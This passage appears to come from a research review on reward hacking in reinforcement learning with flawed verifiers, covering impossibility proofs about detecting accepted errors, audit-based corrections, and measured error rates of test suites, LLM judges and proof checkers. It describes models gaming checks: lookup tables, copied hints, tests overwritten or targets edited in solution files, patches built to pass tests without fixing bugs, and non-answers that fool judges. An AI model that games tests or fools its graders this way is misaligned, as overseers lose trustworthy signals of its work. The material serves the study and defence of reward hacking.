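Only the model with 60% tables is reward hacking at that moment. With 30% tables, tables increase relative to sorts, but so many crashes are turning into passes that sorts become more common too. With 60% tables, fewer crashes are left to convert, so the shift from sorts to tables outweighs the gain from crashes, and sorts become less common.

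In the penalised training that *Wrong the Same Way* describes, the best policy keeps the starting odds between equally rewarded outputs. Without the penalty, the odds in this toy model instead drift towards whichever passing output is already more common.

Real networks share parameters between all their outputs, so the leakage can take other values. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a small artificial task that had eight prompts, each with 48 possible outputs. Two-thirds of the outputs passed at the start. When half of those initial passes were errors, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were errors, it rose and then fell, and when 10% were errors, it kept rising.

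They then held the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected outputs, which changed the initial leakage. At +1, correctness began to fall after a brief rise. At −1 it fell later, and at −3 it rose for the whole run. All three models began with the same acceptance rate and the same share of errors. A developer who measured both exactly would still not have known in which runs correctness would fall, because that also depended on the features of the outputs that the verifier correctly rejected.

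### What the training record cannot reveal

Suppose the developer keeps a complete log of the run, $L_t$, containing every prompt, output and verifier mark, the model's parameters and gradients, and any statistic computed from them. The log's only feedback about correctness comes from the verifier. Moya and colleagues proved three limits on what anyone can do with this log.

Write $R(x,y) = 1$ if the verifier accepts output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $c(x,y) = 1$ if that output is really correct. The log rules out any assignment of correctness under which a rejected output is correct, given the assumption that the verifier never makes that mistake. It leaves the whole class

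$$\mathcal{C}_R = \{c' : c'(x,y) \le R(x,y) \text{ for all } x, y\}$$

This class includes $c = R$, under which everything that passes is correct, and some $c_1$ under which part of what passes is wrong.

Proposition 4.1 concerns detection:

$$\text{Law}_{c=R}(L_t) = \text{Law}_{c=c_1}(L_t)$$

"Law" means the probability distribution, so the record is distributed identically whether or not accepted errors exist. This can be shown by comparing two training runs that start from the same model and use the same random numbers, one in a world where $c = R$ and one in a world where $c = c_1$. Both runs draw the same prompt, the models write the same output, the verifier gives it the same mark, and the training program makes the same update. No step depends on whether the output was correct, so the runs stay identical throughout. An alarm that uses only the record therefore goes off equally often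 in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Proposition 4.2 concerns identifying which passes are false, and it holds even if the developer already knows that some are. Take an assignment $c_1$ in which the passes include both correct outputs and errors, and let $c_2 = R - c_1$, which swaps the two. Both assignments produce the same record, so a monitor gives the same verdict on any particular output under both, and that verdict is wrong under one of them. For every accepted output, there is therefore an assignment under which the monitor errs with probability at least ½, which is no better than random guessing.

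Proposition 4.3 rules out a guarantee of selective control, the standard that accepted errors must become less probable without making correct outputs less probable. In symbols, a controller that adjusts training must ensure

$$\dot{p}_H < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \dot{p}_G \ge 0$$

whenever $p_H$ is above zero. Reversing the assignment swaps $p_H$ and $p_G$. A controller that uses only the record makes the same adjustment under both assignments, so the probability of each group would have to fall under one and not fall under the other. No adjustment can do that.

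This also limits some popular remedies. Many training runs penalise drift from the starting model, and with exact gradients this does bound the damage. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and training starts from the reference model, the rate of accepted errors can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - p(0)}{2\beta}}$$

where $p(0)$ is the initial acceptance rate. With $p(0)$ = 30% and $\beta$ = 10, that is about 19 percentage points. With $\beta$ = 0.001 the bound is far above 100 points and rules nothing out. At any weight, it limits the size of the change and not its direction.

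A penalty on the size of the reward gradient has the same weakness. Moya and colleagues tried four weights for it in their artificial task, judged each run under two opposite assignments of correctness, and found that tuning the penalty only changed which assignment benefited. With no penalty, control was selective at every recorded moment under the first assignment and never under the second. With the largest weight, it was selective less than a quarter of the time under the second and never under the first.

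### How far the limits reach

The record includes the full text of every output, and anyone who reads a lookup table can see that it does not sort. This is consistent with the propositions, which rule out a guarantee that holds for every assignment in $\mathcal{C}_R$, including the one under which tables are correct and real sorts are errors. A reader who knows what sorting means can reject that assignment without the log, using knowledge that did not come from the verifier. The limits therefore do not apply to an LLM judge that understands the request, a person with the specification, or a second set of tests.

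They cover the curves that developers commonly watch, such as the pass rate, the size of the updates and the distance from the starting model. A sudden jump in reward may well be a good warning sign in practice, but its value depends on an assumption about how shortcuts behave, which developers cannot confirm from the log. The *ZIN* theorem is the corresponding result for pooled data.

The argument is older than RLVR. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see a reward which may differ from the true one. For any world, they constructed a second in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same rewards. Behaviour that earns a high true reward in one world therefore earns a low one in the other. They proved that if every reward function and every kind of corruption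 is possible, any agent's worst-case regret (the reward it misses compared with the best policy) is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets full reward for standing in the shower, because water has short-circuited its sensor. The robot cannot tell from its rewards whether the false readings are the high one in the shower or the low ones elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues admit that their result is not surprising, since nothing in that setting ties the observed reward to the true one. Propositions 4.1 to 4.3 are not surprising either, because they follow almost at once from letting any pass be right or wrong. They are still useful because they show that better logging or cleverer statistics cannot supply the missing information. Everitt and colleagues concluded that an agent needs either richer data or some justified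 limit on where the corruption can be.

### Using audits to correct the training direction

An audit supplies one output's missing label, and so rules out every assignment that gives that output the other label. The developer wants a modest number of audits to change the whole model's behaviour, including on unaudited outputs.

The obvious way to reduce accepted errors is to estimate the direction in which they become more likely, $\nabla p_H$, and move the parameters the opposite way, but this can also make correct outputs less likely because the two share parameters and often look alike. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, it initially reduced both.

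Their remedy, projected audit correction, removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. Each update goes as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of outputs and the verifier marks them.
2. The developer audits each accepted output with a known probability $\rho$.
3. The training program estimates $\nabla p_H$ from the errors that the audits found, and gives each of them the weight $1/\rho$ to stand in for those not audited.
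4. It estimates the reward gradient $g_R$, the direction that raises acceptance fastest, from all the verifier's marks.
5. It subtracts from $\nabla p_H$ whatever part lies along $g_R$.
6. It makes the ordinary training update, and moves the parameters against what remains of $\nabla p_H$.

As in an opinion poll, each audited case also represents cases that weren't audited. In the earlier example of fifty audits among 1,000 accepted functions, each of the fifteen tables found would count twenty times. The program can then estimate the direction that makes tables in general more likely, even though it hasn't identified the other tables. The estimate is right on average, but an estimate from a single small batch can point the wrong way.

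In symbols, the correction is

$$u = -\lambda P_\perp \nabla p_H, \qquad P_\perp = I - \frac{g_R\, g_R^{\top}}{\|g_R\|^2}$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $P_\perp$ does the subtraction in step 5. Because $u$ is at right angles to $g_R$, it leaves the growth of $p$ unchanged for the moment. And because $p = p_G + p_H$, any probability that the correction takes from errors must go to correct outputs.

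For example, in the softmax case, ordinary training of the model with 20% sorts, 30% tables and 50% crashes raises the share of sorts at a rate of 0.032 and the share of tables at 0.063, so acceptance grows at 0.095. With $\lambda$ = 3, the correction makes tables decline at 0.022 and sorts grow at 0.117, so acceptance still grows at 0.095. Without the projection, a push with the same $\lambda$ would cut tables faster, at 0.148, but sorts would grow at only 0.054 and acceptance would fall.

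Theorem 5.1 gives the general condition. Accepted errors fall and correct outputs rise whenever

$$\lambda \|P_\perp \nabla p_H\|^2 > \nabla p_H^{\top} g_R$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training makes errors more common, and the left-hand side is the rate at which the correction removes them. In the example, any $\lambda$ above about 2.2 is enough. If $\nabla p_H$ lies entirely along $g_R$, the left-hand side is zero and no $\lambda$ is large enough, because the only immediate way to reduce errors is to reduce passes.

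This part of the theorem assumes that the probabilities change smoothly, that both groups have nonzero probability, and that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. The coverage assumption is very hard to meet if the developer audits a fixed set of outputs, since a model can always write something new. Random audits make it easier to meet, because every accepted output then has some chance of being checked. Partial coverage can also work if the audited errors are similar enough to the others that training the model against them also makes the others less likely.

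The theorem also bounds the hacked share over a stretch of training:

$$q(t) \le b + \bigl(q(0) - b\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad b = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

Here $D$ is the strongest pressure towards errors that the verifier's reward exerts during that time, and $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the correction's effectiveness relative to the share of errors. The initial share of errors fades away, but continued pressure can leave a share of up to $b$. If $D$ = 0.4 and $\lambda\kappa$ = 2, the bound settles at 5%, and doubling the correction's strength halves it. Nobody can check in advance that $\kappa$ will stay above zero, because it depends on policies that training has not reached yet.

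All of this assumes that the verifier accepts every correct output. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. The three limits still hold when the verifier makes such mistakes, because the mistakes only add to the assignments that fit the record. The guarantee for the remedy no longer holds, because total correctness then includes correct outputs that the verifier rejects, and training may eliminate these faster than the correction creates correct outputs that pass.

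### The test on a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, then 121122 becomes 211221211212. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but began wrongly, so copying the hint always passed the check and always gave a wrong answer.

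The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning using GRPO, with 16 outputs in each round. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts, except for the starting model.

| Training | Share of accepted outputs audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
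| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| With unprojected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The five kinds of trained model look almost the same in the verifier's record, though one of them gets nearly everything wrong. Audits were effective even when they covered only a quarter of the accepted outputs, which took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

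The projection, which the theorem depends on, helped earlier on but did not improve the final result. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The set-up made any correction easier. The model already knew how to solve the task and how to copy the hint, so training only had to favour one of two behaviours it had learned from examples. The only kind of shortcut was one the researchers had planted, and the audits were always right. The test prompts combined rules and inputs that the model had seen separately. The experiment shows that a few correctness labels can reverse a strong drift towards a shortcut, but not that they can teach a model to solve a task it would otherwise only fake.

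### Where to audit, and what a caught error should cost

The projection did less well in a follow-up on larger models. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file, and about 25% of its outputs did so when the comparison began. With a version of projected audit correction, this share rose to 64.8% by the last ten of 40 training steps. With the same correction but no projection, it ended at 15.2%.

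These are single runs, and they do not refute Theorem 5.1. The original rule had wrecked the model within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimiser, and the adapted version no longer has the guarantee. They attribute the results to the ordinary reward, which kept reinforcing accepted errors at every step while the projection stopped the correction from opposing it directly. Together with the final scores on the small model, this suggests that the correctness labels account for most of the benefit and that the projection is unnecessary and may be harmful.

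Their own method changes the reward for the errors it catches. It also chooses which outputs to audit by how strongly training is about to reinforce them. GRPO reinforces a passing output most strongly when few others in its group pass. An uncaught error does the most damage in such a group, so the method audits the groups with the fewest passes first.

The size of the penalty matters too. On the puzzles, a pass earned 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2. If the only pass in a group is an error and an audit lowers its reward to 0.2, all the rewards in the group are equal and the group contributes nothing to training. Lowering the reward to −0.8 instead puts the error as far below the failures as it had been above them, so training discourages it as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

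With this penalty and audits of 28% of the passes, cheating on the puzzles fell to 0.08% of outputs. When groups were chosen at random, with the same penalty and auditing rate, cheating was 50.1%. The results were similar on programming problems with a four-billion-parameter model, in three runs of each kind. Auditing 10% of the passes on the programming problems left cheating above 40%, while auditing 20% brought it below 0.3%. A threshold like this is much what one would expect from the condition on strength in Theorem 5.1.

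Li and colleagues also used the starting model to predict whether cheating would disappear during training. They added up the advantages that accepted errors would receive under a given auditing plan, and predicted that cheating would disappear if the total was negative. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs. So a calculation at one point in training can help predict the next 40 steps, at least in these two settings, where the stronger check was easy to run and the researchers treated it as reliable.

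Even perfectly accurate labels can fail to stop cheating if they record whether an answer is correct and not whether the model tampered with the test. In the programming problems, the model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that hacking still emerged in four of ten runs when every truly hacked output was dropped from training. Some outputs overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so they stayed in, and training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution. When Li and colleagues audited every pass but gave caught errors only the ordinary failure reward, between 1.8% and 43.0% of outputs still contained their own tests late in training, compared with at most 0.12% under the harsher penalty.

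## Audits of checkers: how often they accept wrong work

Li and colleagues audited one model's outputs while it trained. Researchers more often audit the checker before any training. They take a fixed set of outputs whose correctness they know, run the checker on them, and count how many wrong outputs it accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

Some studies report a checker's false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Others report precision, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and recall, which is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts.

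A checker's precision also depends on how often the model it checks is right. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If a strong model gets 1,500 of 2,000 answers right, the checker accepts 1,350 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so its precision is 99.3%. If a weak model gets only 100 right, the checker accepts 90 correct answers and 38 wrong ones, so its precision is 70%. High precision on a strong model's answers is therefore weak evidence of high precision on prompts that a model almost never solves, and GRPO reinforces a rare pass most strongly on those prompts.

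### Answer keys

Checkers that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct work. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common rule-based checkers of this kind. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics data sets, collected two responses to each, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses. Two people also labelled a sample of 1,000, which included some science questions. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

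All three programs had a precision of about 0.99 or higher on answers from a strong open reasoning model. Their average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, and one of them fell to 0.78 on the hardest data set. The correct answers they rejected included 45° where the answer key had π/4. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are complicated and have many equivalent forms. Gupta and Joshi put the recall of such rule-based checkers at only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

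Much of this comes from how developers configure the software. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. False positives are rarer, but one checker in the same audit accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

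Rejecting a correct answer wastes the attempt but does not give the model a shortcut to learn. Answer keys are the safest of the common checkers in this respect, as long as only the final answer matters.

### Test suites

Test suites more often accept wrong work, as the three sorting tests did. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On a similar set, MBPP, 15.3% of a model's programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half of these programs turned out to be wrong when inspected, so failing a stricter suite does not prove that a program is wrong.

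*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily an attacker can get wrong patches past larger test suites. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests for the fix. For each task, an attacking language model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix, and wrote up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each patch that passed, along with the project's own fix, on the same 6 to 12 additional inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

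| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the official fix | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the patches were blatant, including one that applied the fix only if it detected that two particular test functions were calling it. Others are harder to classify, since a patch can differ from the official fix and still be a valid repair. The last column is therefore the better estimate of how many tasks accept a wrong patch. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker, not just on the tests.

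Gupta and Joshi quote an earlier figure of 28.5% from this work. Rajan has since corrected it to the 22.4% in the table, because on three of the 14 tasks counted as exploitable, the only passing patches were the official fix. This mistake is easy to make, because when the stronger attacker did not see the official fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix.

An attacker can show that a test suite accepts wrong patches, but an ordinary model may never submit such patches, so Rajan also checked patches that models wrote while trying to solve tasks. One sample of 873 patches came from 5,016 recorded attempts that had passed their tests and that researchers then used to train a coding model. Of the 873, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and the rest of the differences to be harmless or unclear.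 Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases.

The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed errors in 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches, while TestJack, another auditing method, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits used different models and attempts, but the definition of an error probably explains much of the gap. About 40% of the patches Rajan checked differed from the official solution on a stated requirement. Rajan counted a difference as an error only if two model reviewers and then a stricter review agreed that it was one, which excluded nearly all of these patches. The 0.9% is a lower bound, and the 43.5% may include valid alternative solutions.

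### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found mostly the opposite error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks:

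- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

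The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the full 500. The selection also explains why this audit and Rajan's found opposite problems. SWE-bench Verified has some tests that are too strict, which can be found by examining failures, and others that are too loose, which can be found by looking for wrong patches that pass.

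OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 34.1% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks to be broken, and an automated pipeline with a final human check put the figure at 27.4%. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little and let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% in the pipeline's results. Both reviews covered only tasks that an initial filter had flagged, partly from records of failed attempts, so they may have missed test suites that are too easy to pass.

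Tests can still accept wrong work after they have been repaired. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, looked for wrong patches that would pass their tests, and found them for 23 tasks.

### LLM judges

LLM judges can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In another study, a reward model called AceMath-7B-RM erred in the other direction, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

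The error rate can be far higher when someone writes responses to fool the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of responses that contained no solution, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and o1 accepted 6.0%. These models all date from 2024, so current judges may well do better. Size alone does not protect a judge. Huang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time on average against a mathematics model with 72 billion parameters, and 1.2% of the time against a general model of the same size and family.

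Judges are also unreliable at checking other checkers. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the official fix. A judge then assessed whether each new test would block the patch it targeted. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's yes answers, and 31 of those were right.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker can be almost completely reliable about the claim it checks. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. But someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and the kernel cannot check that translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited these translations in five benchmarks.

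Some translation errors come from Lean's conventions. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers and any division by zero as 0, so a formula can look like the original but mean something else. Other translations leave out part of the problem, such as a request to find when the two sides of an inequality are equal. In one combinatorics problem, the formal assumptions contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof passed.

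The automated search produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problem statements. This count includes false alarms and treats versions of the same benchmark as separate, so it is not an error rate. For 398 of the warnings, a mechanical demonstration, such as a counterexample to the statement, shows that something is wrong. Just over half of these 398 come from a single benchmark.

Translation errors can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 statements that were impossible to prove, and two models proved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model proved three and the other proved two. On another benchmark, pass rates fell when they used a version in which weakened statements had been repaired. The two effects can partly cancel, so a score can look ordinary even when both are present.

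The same thing has happened with a research problem, number 124 in a list posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. Aristotle had proved the statement it was given, so better proof checking would not have helped. Someone has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, which is feasible for one famous theorem but much harder for a training set of thousands. Language models are a limited substitute. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right.

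Older versions of Lean also had a bug that let one command report success without a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

### Why checkers miss shortcuts

In many of these cases the checker works as designed, and the fault is that it tests a property that usually but not always accompanies a correct answer. For example, Rajan found a grader for scientific computing tasks that checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each results table. When Rajan deliberately corrupted a correct table by replacing the locations of the optima with "not a number", the grader still gave it full marks. An AI agent told to look for exploits had found none in any of the 61 science tasks it finished, so a failed attack does not establish that a grader is sound.

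A test can also check the right property on too few inputs. The wrong patches for the repaired SWE-Bench Pro included a program meant to rewrite database queries that was just a table of the 16 tested queries, and a security option that blocked only the two arguments in the tests. More tests would catch these patches, but any fixed list of inputs leaves other inputs untested.

Most checkers also ignore how the model reached its answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The patch passes the tests regardless of how the model found the parameter. Whether relying on memory is a shortcut depends on the intended task. The patch works, which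 is all a user needs, but it is poor evidence that the model can fix bugs it has never seen.

Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

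$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors were unrelated, $\bar{\phi}$ would be 0 and nine judges would count as nine. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

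A panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and its best single member reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

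These were not judgements about code or mathematics, and Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But a test on choosing the better of two responses gave a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, so the problem is not confined to ambiguous sentences. Adding eight more judges probably would not catch most of what the first one missed.

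### What happened when a model trained against the checkers

Huang and colleagues then used their checkers to provide the reward in training, which few audits do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using GRPO. In every run, the rule-based checker marked each answer first. In some runs, a small LLM judge then rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. This keeps the precision of the rules for most answers while letting the judge accept correct answers written in an unusual form.

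The researchers estimated the true reward by having GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems sampled at each checkpoint. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but it did not supply the training reward, so training did not push the model to exploit those mistakes.

The first judge was an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. It raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 with the rules alone to 57.3, and increased training time by 25.7%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same judge on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. This made it more accurate on the fixed test set, but the model trained against it did worse.

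| Judge added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Highest success rate among six kinds of attack | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% | Score of 57.3, no hacking detected |
| The same judge after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | Score of 55.6 at best, then collapse |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% | No hacking detected |

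The precision and recall are for answers that the rules had rejected, the only ones the judge sees. With the fine-tuned judge, training looked normal for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The model had begun submitting outputs with no mathematics, and the judge accepted them. The 55.6 is the best checkpoint's score, so it understates the damage by the end of the run.

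The third judge, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges that reason in text are easier to fool because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning. The attack results fit this explanation, but xVerify also differs from the fine-tuned judge in size and training data, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

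The attack rates were a better warning than accuracy, but they were not sufficient. The untrained judge failed on about a quarter of the examples of one kind of attack, but the model in training never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues think the model was too weak to find it. If so, the same judge could fail with a stronger model, and testing the judge alone would not show when.

A fixed test set can also go out of date without any deliberate attack. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge, working without an answer key, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, because the stronger model's wrong answers were more convincing. They suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how often a model in training produces errors it can exploit, but none of the 58 studies they surveyed measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

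## Training experiments with flawed verifiers: when models learn the shortcut

To follow a verifier's errors through training, researchers need to know which passing outputs are correct. The cleanest experiments use tasks for which a program can compute the right answer. Researchers add a known flaw to a copy of that program and use the flawed copy to reward the model, while the original scores every rollout. The model never receives the original program's scores, so training cannot exploit them.

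A second run, rewarded by the intact program, shows how much the damage to the verifier harmed training. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the comparison is strong evidence that the damage caused the difference in results. But the researchers choose the flaws, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often real verifiers have them.

### Random errors and the J formula

The simplest kind of damage is to reverse some verdicts at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training with GRPO. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is

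$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that judges answers at random has a $J$ of 0. If wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, $J$ is negative.

If the model is right half the time, its average reward in this example is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Correct answers therefore get an average advantage of about +0.70, and wrong answers get about −0.70. With a perfect verifier, these would be +1 and −1. The verifier's errors slow training by about 30% but don't change its direction.

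Rad and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that gives either a good or a bad answer to a prompt. If $p$ is the probability of a bad answer, it changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive as long as the model gives both kinds of answer, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. Bad answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. In this analysis, random errors with a positive $J$ delay learning but do not change where it ends.

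Rad and colleagues found the same reversal at $J$ = 0 when they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems. Real training runs stop after a fixed time, so a delay can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in this experiment scored 20.8 without errors, but at $J$ = 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

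Some models tolerate even more noise. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though the formula predicts only slower learning at the resulting $J$ of 0.4.

### Errors that a model can trigger

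The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a particular feature of the output makes a wrong answer pass. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained for 500 steps with various flaws in the verifier, then measured accuracy on 500 new problems.

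| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
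| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The $J$ formula cannot explain the last row. That verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its false negative rate is zero and $J$ cannot be negative. Accuracy might then stall, but it would not fall if all wrong answers were alike. However, wrong answers containing "python" always pass and other wrong answers never do, so the model can raise its reward by shifting from other wrong answers to ones that contain "python".

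The two trigger words have such different effects because of the text that accompanies them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Their learning stopped early because nearly every output passed, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which all rewards are equal. Models rewarded for "python" replaced a working method with Python-like code, which nothing executed, followed by an invented result.

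To predict which of these would happen, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*_1$ to $A^*_n$ are the advantages that these outputs would get from an exact verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. These four show the pattern:

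| Trigger phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
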